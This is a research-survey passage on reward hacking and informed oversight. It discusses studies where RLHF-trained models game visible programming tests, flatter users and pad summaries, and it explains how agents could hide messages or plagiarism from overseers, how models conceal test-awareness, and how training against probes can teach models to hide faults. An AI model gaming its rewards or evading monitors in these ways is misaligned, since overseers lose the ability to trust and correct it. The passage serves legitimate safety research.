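*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book still presents these curves as the seminal result, and newer experiments have produced similar ones with much larger proxies. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The first tested whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, the second was summarization, and the third was programming with visible tests that a model can pass without solving the problem.

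On summaries, true performance peaked early and then declined while the proxy score rose. On the disagreement task, the two scores rose together for a long time before diverging, so early checks would not have revealed a problem. The result was worst in programming, where the proxy score rose faster once the model found ways around the tests, and true performance fell below that of the starting model.

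That last curve seems inconsistent with another result in the same paper. After ordinary RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 37.1% of held-out programming tests, up from 31.6%. The curve and the pass rate must measure different things or different stages of training, so "collapse" is too strong a word for the finished model's ability to program. However, the model gamed the visible tests in 56.9% of cases, compared with 3.8% before.

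### Fixed reward models and retrained critics

One of the researchers who ran the 2022 experiments objected in an online discussion to treating these curves as evidence about GANs. Both involve a model that learns to satisfy a learned critic, but the reward model in the experiments trained only on answers from the original language model, while a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples. The curves are more comparable to the Fréchet hacking that results when image generators train against fixed features.

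Retraining should help a reward model as well. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a reward model fitted to fresh answers at each stage. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k.$$

Four stages add about $1.39\,bd$ and sixteen add twice that, so each further stage helps less. The gain comes entirely from the term that bends the curve downward. Adding stages does not remove losses from random error, which lower $a$. These figures are calculated from the fitted formula, not measured in an experiment.

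The same commenter thought that mode collapse was largely unrelated to over-optimization. The penalized optimum supports this. If the padded answer in the table were truly the best one, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would still give it 99.96% of the probability. The model would lose its variety without over-optimization, because the reward model was right. Over-optimization can also occur without a loss of variety. For example, a reward model that overvalues length can lead to thousands of different long answers.

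A discriminator can also serve directly as a reward model. Suppose $p$ is the distribution we want to imitate. The log-odds of an ideal discriminator that separates $p$ from the reference model's output are $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and using them as the reward gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is $p$, so maximizing the score reproduces the target. With a smaller $\beta$, the output overshoots the target. If the target contains two kinds of image in a ratio of 60 to 40 and the reference model produces them equally, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 69 to 31 and $\beta = 0.1$ gives 98 to 2. A fixed discriminator does not correct this, but one retrained on the new output gives the first kind a lower score because it is now overrepresented.

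Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, built GAN-RM, a reward model for image and video generators. It uses a small trainable network to turn features from CLIP's image network into a score. For image quality, GAN-RM learned to distinguish 500 chosen target images from the generator's output, without any human comparisons. It then ranked ten generated images for each prompt, and the generator trained on about 20,000 pairs of a best and a worst image. The process can be repeated, with GAN-RM retrained each round on the current generator's images.

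Liu and colleagues report results that match or beat those of a method that used a million human preferences. Most of their measures of image quality were also learned scores, so the comparison depends partly on what those scores overlook. The discriminator also learns what counts as quality from the 500 target images. If those images are all sharp and brightly lit, nothing in them teaches the discriminator to reward the sharpness but not the lighting.

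GAN-RM can correct a wrong weight when a new round of images exposes it. But if CLIP's features don't capture a fault, retraining the small network on top of them will not help, and a few hundred images is little data for learning better features.

### Changing the weights on existing features

Changing only the weights on a reward model's features is the simplest way to test whether a fault is missing from those features or just has the wrong weight. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) applied this test to eight open reward models.

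They first assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a version containing one deliberate fault. In 784 pairs, the questions concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model inserted the faults, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of general instructions. The faults include unsupported appeals to authority, missing steps of reasoning, flattery, and the removal of necessary caveats. In the 784 professional pairs, the faulty answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so the reward models could not use length to tell them apart.

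The eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These averages include some very poor results, such as one model's 21% on the pairs in which the faulty answer lacked its caveats. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of professional fault it handled worst. For each kind, they took the training pairs that the model ranked wrongly and averaged the difference in features between the faulty and the good answer. This gives a direction $v$ along which the model's score rises with the fault. If $P$ projects onto the space that these directions span, the edit is

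$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{new}}\cdot v = (1-\alpha)\, w\cdot v.$$

Suppose the fault raises the score by 0.8 along $v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the rise disappears and the reward model becomes blind to that direction. Training against it would then leave the odds between faulty and sound answers as they were under the reference model, other things being equal. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the fault lowers the score by 0.2. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model on a small reserved set of pairs, and every value was above 1, so penalizing these directions evidently worked better than ignoring them.

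The table shows the share of test pairs in which the good answer scored higher. The fine-tuned models are ordinary reward models trained further on the same faulty pairs, mixed with five times as many general comparisons.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted faults, original | Targeted, fine-tuned | Targeted, edited | Other faults, original | Other faults, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.25 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
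| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 1.10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| GRM Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.25 | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.25 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 2.50 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| FsfairX Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.75 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.10 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
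| InternLM2, 20 billion | 1.60 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted faults, although the eight gains in their table average 24.0. Either gain is large, especially since the directions came from a subset of fewer than 160 training pairs. Because the rest of the network never changed and the test pairs were new, the features must already have distinguished many of these faulty answers from good ones, but the weights on those features were wrong.

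The edit can also remove useful information, because a direction that separates overconfident answers from careful ones may also represent legitimate confidence. Performance on the other faults fell slightly for three of the eight models. In one category, polished writing that hides a mistake, performance fell for four models, by up to 4.7 points.

The test pairs also stay the same while the language model changes during training. Correcting the reward model along three or four directions out of thousands leaves many others that training could exploit, and the test pairs don't measure how soon that would happen.

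### Reading the reward model's features during training

Adversarial Reward Auditing, which Beigi and colleagues published in February, searches for such directions automatically. It freezes the reward model and trains two other networks, the Hacker and the Auditor. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers with high reward scores. The Auditor takes the reward model's last layer of features and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when this estimate is low, so each network adapts to the other.

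The Auditor learns from good answers in the preference data and bad ones from the Hacker. Some high-scoring Hacker answers may really be good, so Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with the score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ is the cosine between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both in feature space. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4 and the cosine is 0.2, then $G = 2$ and $S = 1.6$. In this example, the Hacker's answer has gained a lot of reward by moving in an unusual direction. The Auditor also keeps training on older Hacker answers that it failed to catch, much like the pool of past comparisons in adversarial distillation.

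In the next stage, the Auditor is frozen too and a fresh language model trains on the gated reward

$$r_{\text{gated}}(y) = r(y)\,A(y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A(y)$ is the Auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that scores 4 but has an estimate of 0.2 earns 0.16, while one that scores 3 with an estimate of 0.9 earns 2.43. (The formula makes sense only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative one would reward the answer.)

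The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The retrained reward model in the table used the Hacker's answers as extra preference data and had no Auditor.

| Training | Gives in to user's disagreement | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Games visible tests | Passes held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
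| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The drift penalty reduced every fault but also removed much of the benefit of training, as the earlier curves would suggest. The Auditor reduced the faults further and kept nearly all of the benefit. It also did better than the reward model retrained on the same Hacker answers, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before RLHF.

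Beigi and colleagues also compared 500 good answers with 500 exploitative ones, all with high reward scores. The average reward was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, so the score barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the reward model's features contain a signal of exploitation that its output discards, which makes this another case of faults that are present in the features but wrongly weighted.

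That comparison has a weakness because the good answers came from the preference data, and the Auditor had been trained to tell such answers from the Hacker's. It is in effect a discriminator, so it could do well by recognizing the Hacker's style. In a different test, the Auditor did less well, ranking a good answer above an exploitative one about 82% of the time. The drops in gaming and padded summaries are stronger evidence because those measures do not depend on the Auditor.

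An Auditor trained on one fault did not always recognize another. One trained on either giving in to users or padding summaries detected the other fairly well, ranking correctly about 75% to 77% of the time. Transfer between either of these faults and gaming programming tests was weaker, with correct rankings 55% to 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The faults themselves spread more easily than the ability to detect them. With the Llama 2 model, a Hacker trained only to game programming tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

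Auditing requires access to the reward model. When only the trained chatbot and its reference model are available, the penalized optimum offers another route, because we can rearrange it to recover the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this quantity by training a network to tell the chatbot's answers from the reference model's. It then splits the estimate into contributions from many simple features and flags those that contribute unusually much on a few known examples of exploitation. The flagged features detected exploitation with over 90% precision. Further training that removed the reward for those features, or penalized them, reduced exploitation.

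This method can find what a reward model wrongly encouraged, but not what it ignored. When two answers get the same score, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, so the ratio between the two models does not distinguish them. In the example of three answers, the method would expose the padding but miss the subtle error.

### Training on adversarial edits

Developers can also retrain the reward model to resist manipulation instead of adding an auditor. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) presents such a method. One kind of attack in the paper makes small changes to an answer that raters rejected until it outscores the answer they chose. Some of these attacks change characters or words at random, some use the reward model's gradients to pick replacements, and others use a language model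 to pick words that read naturally. Another kind inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

During training, they make an edited copy $\tilde y$ of each answer and add the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; r(\tilde y) - r(y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero unless the edit raises the score. They also train on small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. For the first three attacks, it gives in brackets the average number of steps, with unsuccessful attacks counted at the limit of 512.

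| Training of the reward model | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| On random edits only | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| On inserted sentences only | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| On all types combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

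Combined training made most attacks harder and lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Training against one kind of fault gave only partial protection against the others. Natural word swaps, which no version trained on, almost always succeeded eventually. The search was extensive, with 256 candidates at each step, so these success rates are more useful for comparing the reward models than for estimating how often a chatbot would produce such edits by chance.

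Tamber and colleagues then used their reward models for RLHF. Chatbots trained with the combined version drifted less from the reference model. Another language model judged their answers better in about 46% of comparisons, worse in 39% to 43%, and tied in the rest. This advantage is statistically reliable but small.

Less drift alone probably does not explain it. With the ordinary reward model, doubling the drift penalty made the chatbot's results worse, so those runs do not seem to have passed the peak of the curve. This also makes them weak evidence that the new reward models prevent over-optimization, which would show up most clearly in longer training.

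An edit can change the score only if it changes the features, so these edits must have changed the features, and the reward models gave those changes the wrong weight. But Tamber and colleagues retrained the entire network, including the features, so their results don't show which part of the retraining mattered. One could test this by freezing the features, retraining only the last layer on the same edits, and comparing the results. If that worked much less well, the original features probably did not separate meaningless edits from real improvements in a way that a weighted sum could use. Retraining the last layer would not help with errors that leave no trace in the features, such as a false claim about a file that the reward model never received.

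## Overseers that know less than the system they judge

A chatbot that makes a false claim about a file may have all the information needed to know that the claim is wrong, even though its reward model never received the file. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named this general difficulty the informed oversight problem in 2016. In his account, an overseer's score is a sound training signal only if the overseer can learn what the system knows about its own output.

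Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about that agenda, starts from the premise that future general AI systems may have much in common with today's machine learning systems. If so, developers will probably train those future systems on scores too.

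### Plagiarism

In Christiano's original example, a system is trained to make original art, but its overseer cannot tell it from plagiarism. The system can copy a picture with a single lookup. If the source is one of a million pictures, the overseer may have to compare the output with all of them to detect the copying, although the system could reveal it by naming the source. An overseer can therefore have better judgment and more computing power than the system and still know less about where a particular picture came from.

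Write $V$ for the true value of an output $y$ and $K$ for everything else the overseer knows. The best score the overseer can give is

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid y, K].$$

Suppose an original picture is worth 10 and a copy is worth 0. If the overseer knows that half the pictures are copies but cannot tell which, they will give every picture a 5. These scores are right on average, but they give the system no reason to prefer original work. An overseer who doesn't suspect copying does worse, because copies of good pictures may look better than anything the system can paint on its own.

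Giving the overseer all the system's data may not be enough. Christiano later used the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer could read all the logs the agent reads and still not understand what the agent has worked out from them. The overseer might then approve a defense that the agent has good reason to expect will fail.

The overseer's task is smaller if it needs to know only the facts that would change its judgment and most of what the system computes is irrelevant, but someone still has to recognize the relevant facts. In the security example, the decisive fact might be one line in a long log.

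### Hidden messages and adversarial imitators

The other standard example is a picture with a hidden message in it. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Informed oversight* points out that a short proof can show that such an output is bad, but no short proof can show that it is good. The proof that it is bad is the key that decodes the message. Only an agent that hid a message has such a key, and an honest agent cannot prove that no key exists. The seed of a pseudorandom generator is a similar proof, since it shows that the generator produced a given output. Sudoku is easier to oversee because an agent that has solved a puzzle can show its solution, and the overseer can reward it for doing so.

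In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues consider systems that learn to imitate people by training against a discriminator. If such a system hid messages in its pictures, an ideal discriminator would reject them, because people's pictures don't contain those messages. A real discriminator rejects only what it can detect, and hiding a message can take much less work than finding one. The discriminator may therefore need to be far more capable than the imitator to enforce faithful imitation. But ordinary imitation training doesn't reward hiding information. CycleGAN's generators hid information because a second loss rewarded them for it.

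Arbital considers a fix that rewards the agent for choosing its output in a provably random way. An agent that picks one of 1,024 equally good pictures can send a 10-bit message through its choice, and having a public lottery pick instead prevents this. According to Arbital, the fix probably would not work for very different problems.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggests making penalties larger when detection is unlikely. Suppose we can list $N$ pieces of advice, such as possible keys, at least one of which would expose any hidden message. The overseer tries one at random and, if it exposes a message, imposes $N$ times the intended penalty. The expected penalty is then at least as large as if detection were certain. With 1,000 possible keys and an intended penalty of 5 points, an agent that hides messages loses 5,000 points about once in 1,000 attempts.

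Saunders assumes that the agent correctly models this arrangement. An agent that learned only by trial and error would usually go hundreds of attempts without a penalty, and with a 1,000-bit key it would never receive one. Someone also has to write the list of advice, which is hard when nobody knows what form the concealment will take.

### Scores that omit something people value

An overseer's score may also omit something people care about. Economists have long studied the similar problem of contracts that do not cover every outcome, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their ideas to AI. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model the damage such an omission can do.

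Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$. A person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Feasible states satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute has a lower limit. A robot maximizes a proxy that rises with $J<L$ of the attributes and ignores the others.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy objective ends at its lower limit. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

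For example, suppose $U=\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, the budget is $a+b=10$, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The proxy is $\sqrt a$, and the robot starts with $a=1$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

True value rises until the split is even and then falls, much like the curves for over-optimized reward models. But here the proxy measures $a$ perfectly throughout, so the decline comes entirely from leaving out $b$.

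The loss in this example is limited because $b$ cannot fall below zero. The second theorem, the paper's main result, gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Maximizing any fixed incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that unlimited loss is guaranteed only under this condition.

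For example, if the budget stays at 10 but $b$ can go far below zero, and $U=-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$, an even split gives a utility of about $-0.01$. Utility falls to about $-148$ with $a=15$ and $b=-5$, and to about $-22{,}000$ with $a=20$ and $b=-10$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for the other two, the total is 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The total falls to 14.1, a limited loss. They present this as a case of the second theorem, but the theorem assumes that the constraint function always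 rises with each attribute, and a sum of squares falls when a negative attribute rises toward zero.

### When an omission is harmless

The theorems depend on competition for resources. If $a$ and $b$ each had a separate budget of 5, raising $a$ would take nothing from $b$. A robot optimizing the proxy would then have no reason to raise or lower $b$.

Competition alone does not guarantee harm. If utility were $a+b$, moving a unit from one to the other would leave the total unchanged, so the person would lose nothing as long as the robot wasted nothing. A proxy can also set a target for $a$ instead of rewarding as much of it as possible. A target of $a=5$ would be met at the best split in the table, although it would not stop $b$ from falling for some other reason.

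Whether attributes compete in a trained network has to be tested. They plausibly do in image generators, because rendering common textures in detail and drawing rare objects can use the same limited capacity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. Suppose it starts with $a=1$ and $b=4$, leaving half the budget unspent. It can then raise $a$ to 6 without changing $b$, which lifts true value from 3 to 4.45. If the budget were already spent, nothing could improve. The remedy also requires the robot to avoid affecting a long and perhaps unknown list of things.

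The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly. Against a worst-case robot, which might destroy a great deal of $b$ for a tiny gain in $a$, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. More is possible if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. The person then chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

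$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource. With $a=1$ and $b=9$, the sensitivities are 0.5 and about 0.17, so a proxy based on $a$ does good at first. At $a=5$ they are equal, and the person has to stop. The guarantee covers only a neighborhood of the current state, so the robot must not change the world faster than the person can respond.

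With the remedies combined, the process converges to the best possible state if the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the robot holds the others constant.

Every revision requires the person to observe the state, including the omitted attributes, and to know how much each attribute matters. An overseer who never learns that $b$ is falling will not know when to change the proxy. The interactive remedy assumes that much of the informed oversight problem is already solved.

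### Explanations, critiques and capable assistants

The system itself might supply the missing information. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to explain each action, with a reward that adds the overseer's evaluation to a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this fails when a good explanation lowers the evaluation.

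Suppose an overseer gives an original picture 6 points and a copied picture 9 if it doesn't know the picture is a copy, or 0 if the agent admits it. A full explanation of how the picture was made adds 2. The agent does best by concealing a copy, which earns 9 points, while an original with an explanation earns 8 and an admitted copy with an explanation earns 2. Raising the bonus to 4 makes the explained original the best choice, with 10 points, but a large bonus also favors simple pictures that are easy to explain. If the overseer cannot check explanations, a detailed lie about how the agent painted the picture may earn the full bonus.

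Another approach is to reward a second model for finding faults, so that the first does not have to report its own. This works well for plagiarism, because once the critic names the source, the overseer only has to compare two pictures. It helps much less when even a capable critic would struggle to find the fault, as with a well-hidden message, because the overseer then learns little from hearing no criticism.

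Overseers who rely on AI assistants also inherit the assistants' blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. People may also be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments.

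Review alone can increase the share of errors that are hard to catch. Suppose that out of 100 results, 80 are sound, 10 contain errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 contain errors that they catch only 10% of the time. If reviewers accept all the sound results, they accept 90 in total, of which 1 has an easy error and 9 have hard ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 11%, but the hard errors grow from half of all errors to nine-tenths. Training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts would increase that share further, because it would make the agent more likely to produce whatever they accept.

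A second reviewer helps only where it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training methods. In its view, the two leading approaches are scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising work that people find hard to judge, and training agents on tasks that people can judge in the hope that good behavior carries over.

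### Reading a model's internal activity

An overseer can also examine what a model computes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has become more urgent at the AI company Anthropic because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text gives monitors less information. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

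The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the score. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal using little enough compute to monitor models in real time.

Some methods do not need a trained classifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons by when they fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that further training had hidden in a model. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making models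 forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An overseer who saw only the models' answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Other tools turn internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. They found cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and they checked such findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions outperformed agents without them and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

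Changing a model's internal activity can show whether that activity affects behavior. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behavior, the model never took the misaligned action, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80 of them. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed directions in its activity that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of these directions suppressed, the model took misaligned actions up to 8% or 9% of the time, although the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings, and suppressing random directions had no such effect.

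The behavioral test alone had therefore made the model look better than it was. This does not show that the model was scheming. Even the worst result was no worse than its predecessor's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

These methods do not yet give an overseer access to everything a system knows. The training used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that turning its activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to base production monitors on it. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

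A probe is also a feature-based critic, so like a reward model it may lack the right features or weight them wrongly. Training it also requires labeled examples, which are hard to get when the overseer cannot recognize the fault. One solution is to produce the fault deliberately. For plagiarism, developers could have a model copy known pictures and paint original ones, then train the probe to tell the two apart.

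Anthropic tested auditors in a blind exercise by planting a fault in a model. One team trained the model to pursue the hidden objective of favoring behaviors that reward models supposedly score highly. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data, but were not told the objective. After an open-ended investigation, they were given one of the 52 behaviors the model had learned and had to explain what caused that behavior. The first team could grade the explanations because it knew the answer, which is impossible when nobody knows a model's faults.

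### Using an overseer to check or to train

In the blind exercise, the auditors' findings did not feed back into the model's training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to go further by determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", flagging deception and reward hacking during training, and training the model against those flags.

Training a model against a probe's flag can remove the flag in two ways. The model may stop committing the fault, or it may keep committing it while its internal activity changes enough that the probe no longer detects it. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself favor stopping the fault over hiding it.

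Training against a probe can improve a model and still leave people worse protected than using the probe only as a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's answers are faulty, and a probe flags 95% of the faulty answers and 1% of the sound ones. Used only as a filter, the probe withholds about 10% of all answers, and about 0.6% of the answers that pass are faulty. Now suppose that training against the probe reduces faults to 4% of answers, but the probe misses all the faults that remain. About 4% of the answers that pass are then faulty, roughly seven times the share when the probe was only a filter.

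Reading a model's internal activity during training does not have to create this pressure. Lindsey wants interpretability tools to catch misaligned behavior as it happens in training and deployment, and the tools can do this without their output being added to the reward. People can then investigate what caused the behavior and correct the data or the task that encouraged it.

A probe used only to check models still influences which model developers end up with if they act on its readings. Choosing one of eight trained models by its probe readings conveys at most three bits about the probe, far less than a penalty applied at every training step. The influence grows if developers keep revising a model until the readings look good. A developer who wants to train with a probe can keep a second one, based on different features, only for checking. Retesting both on newly planted faults would show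 whether they still detect the kinds of fault the developer knows how to plant.
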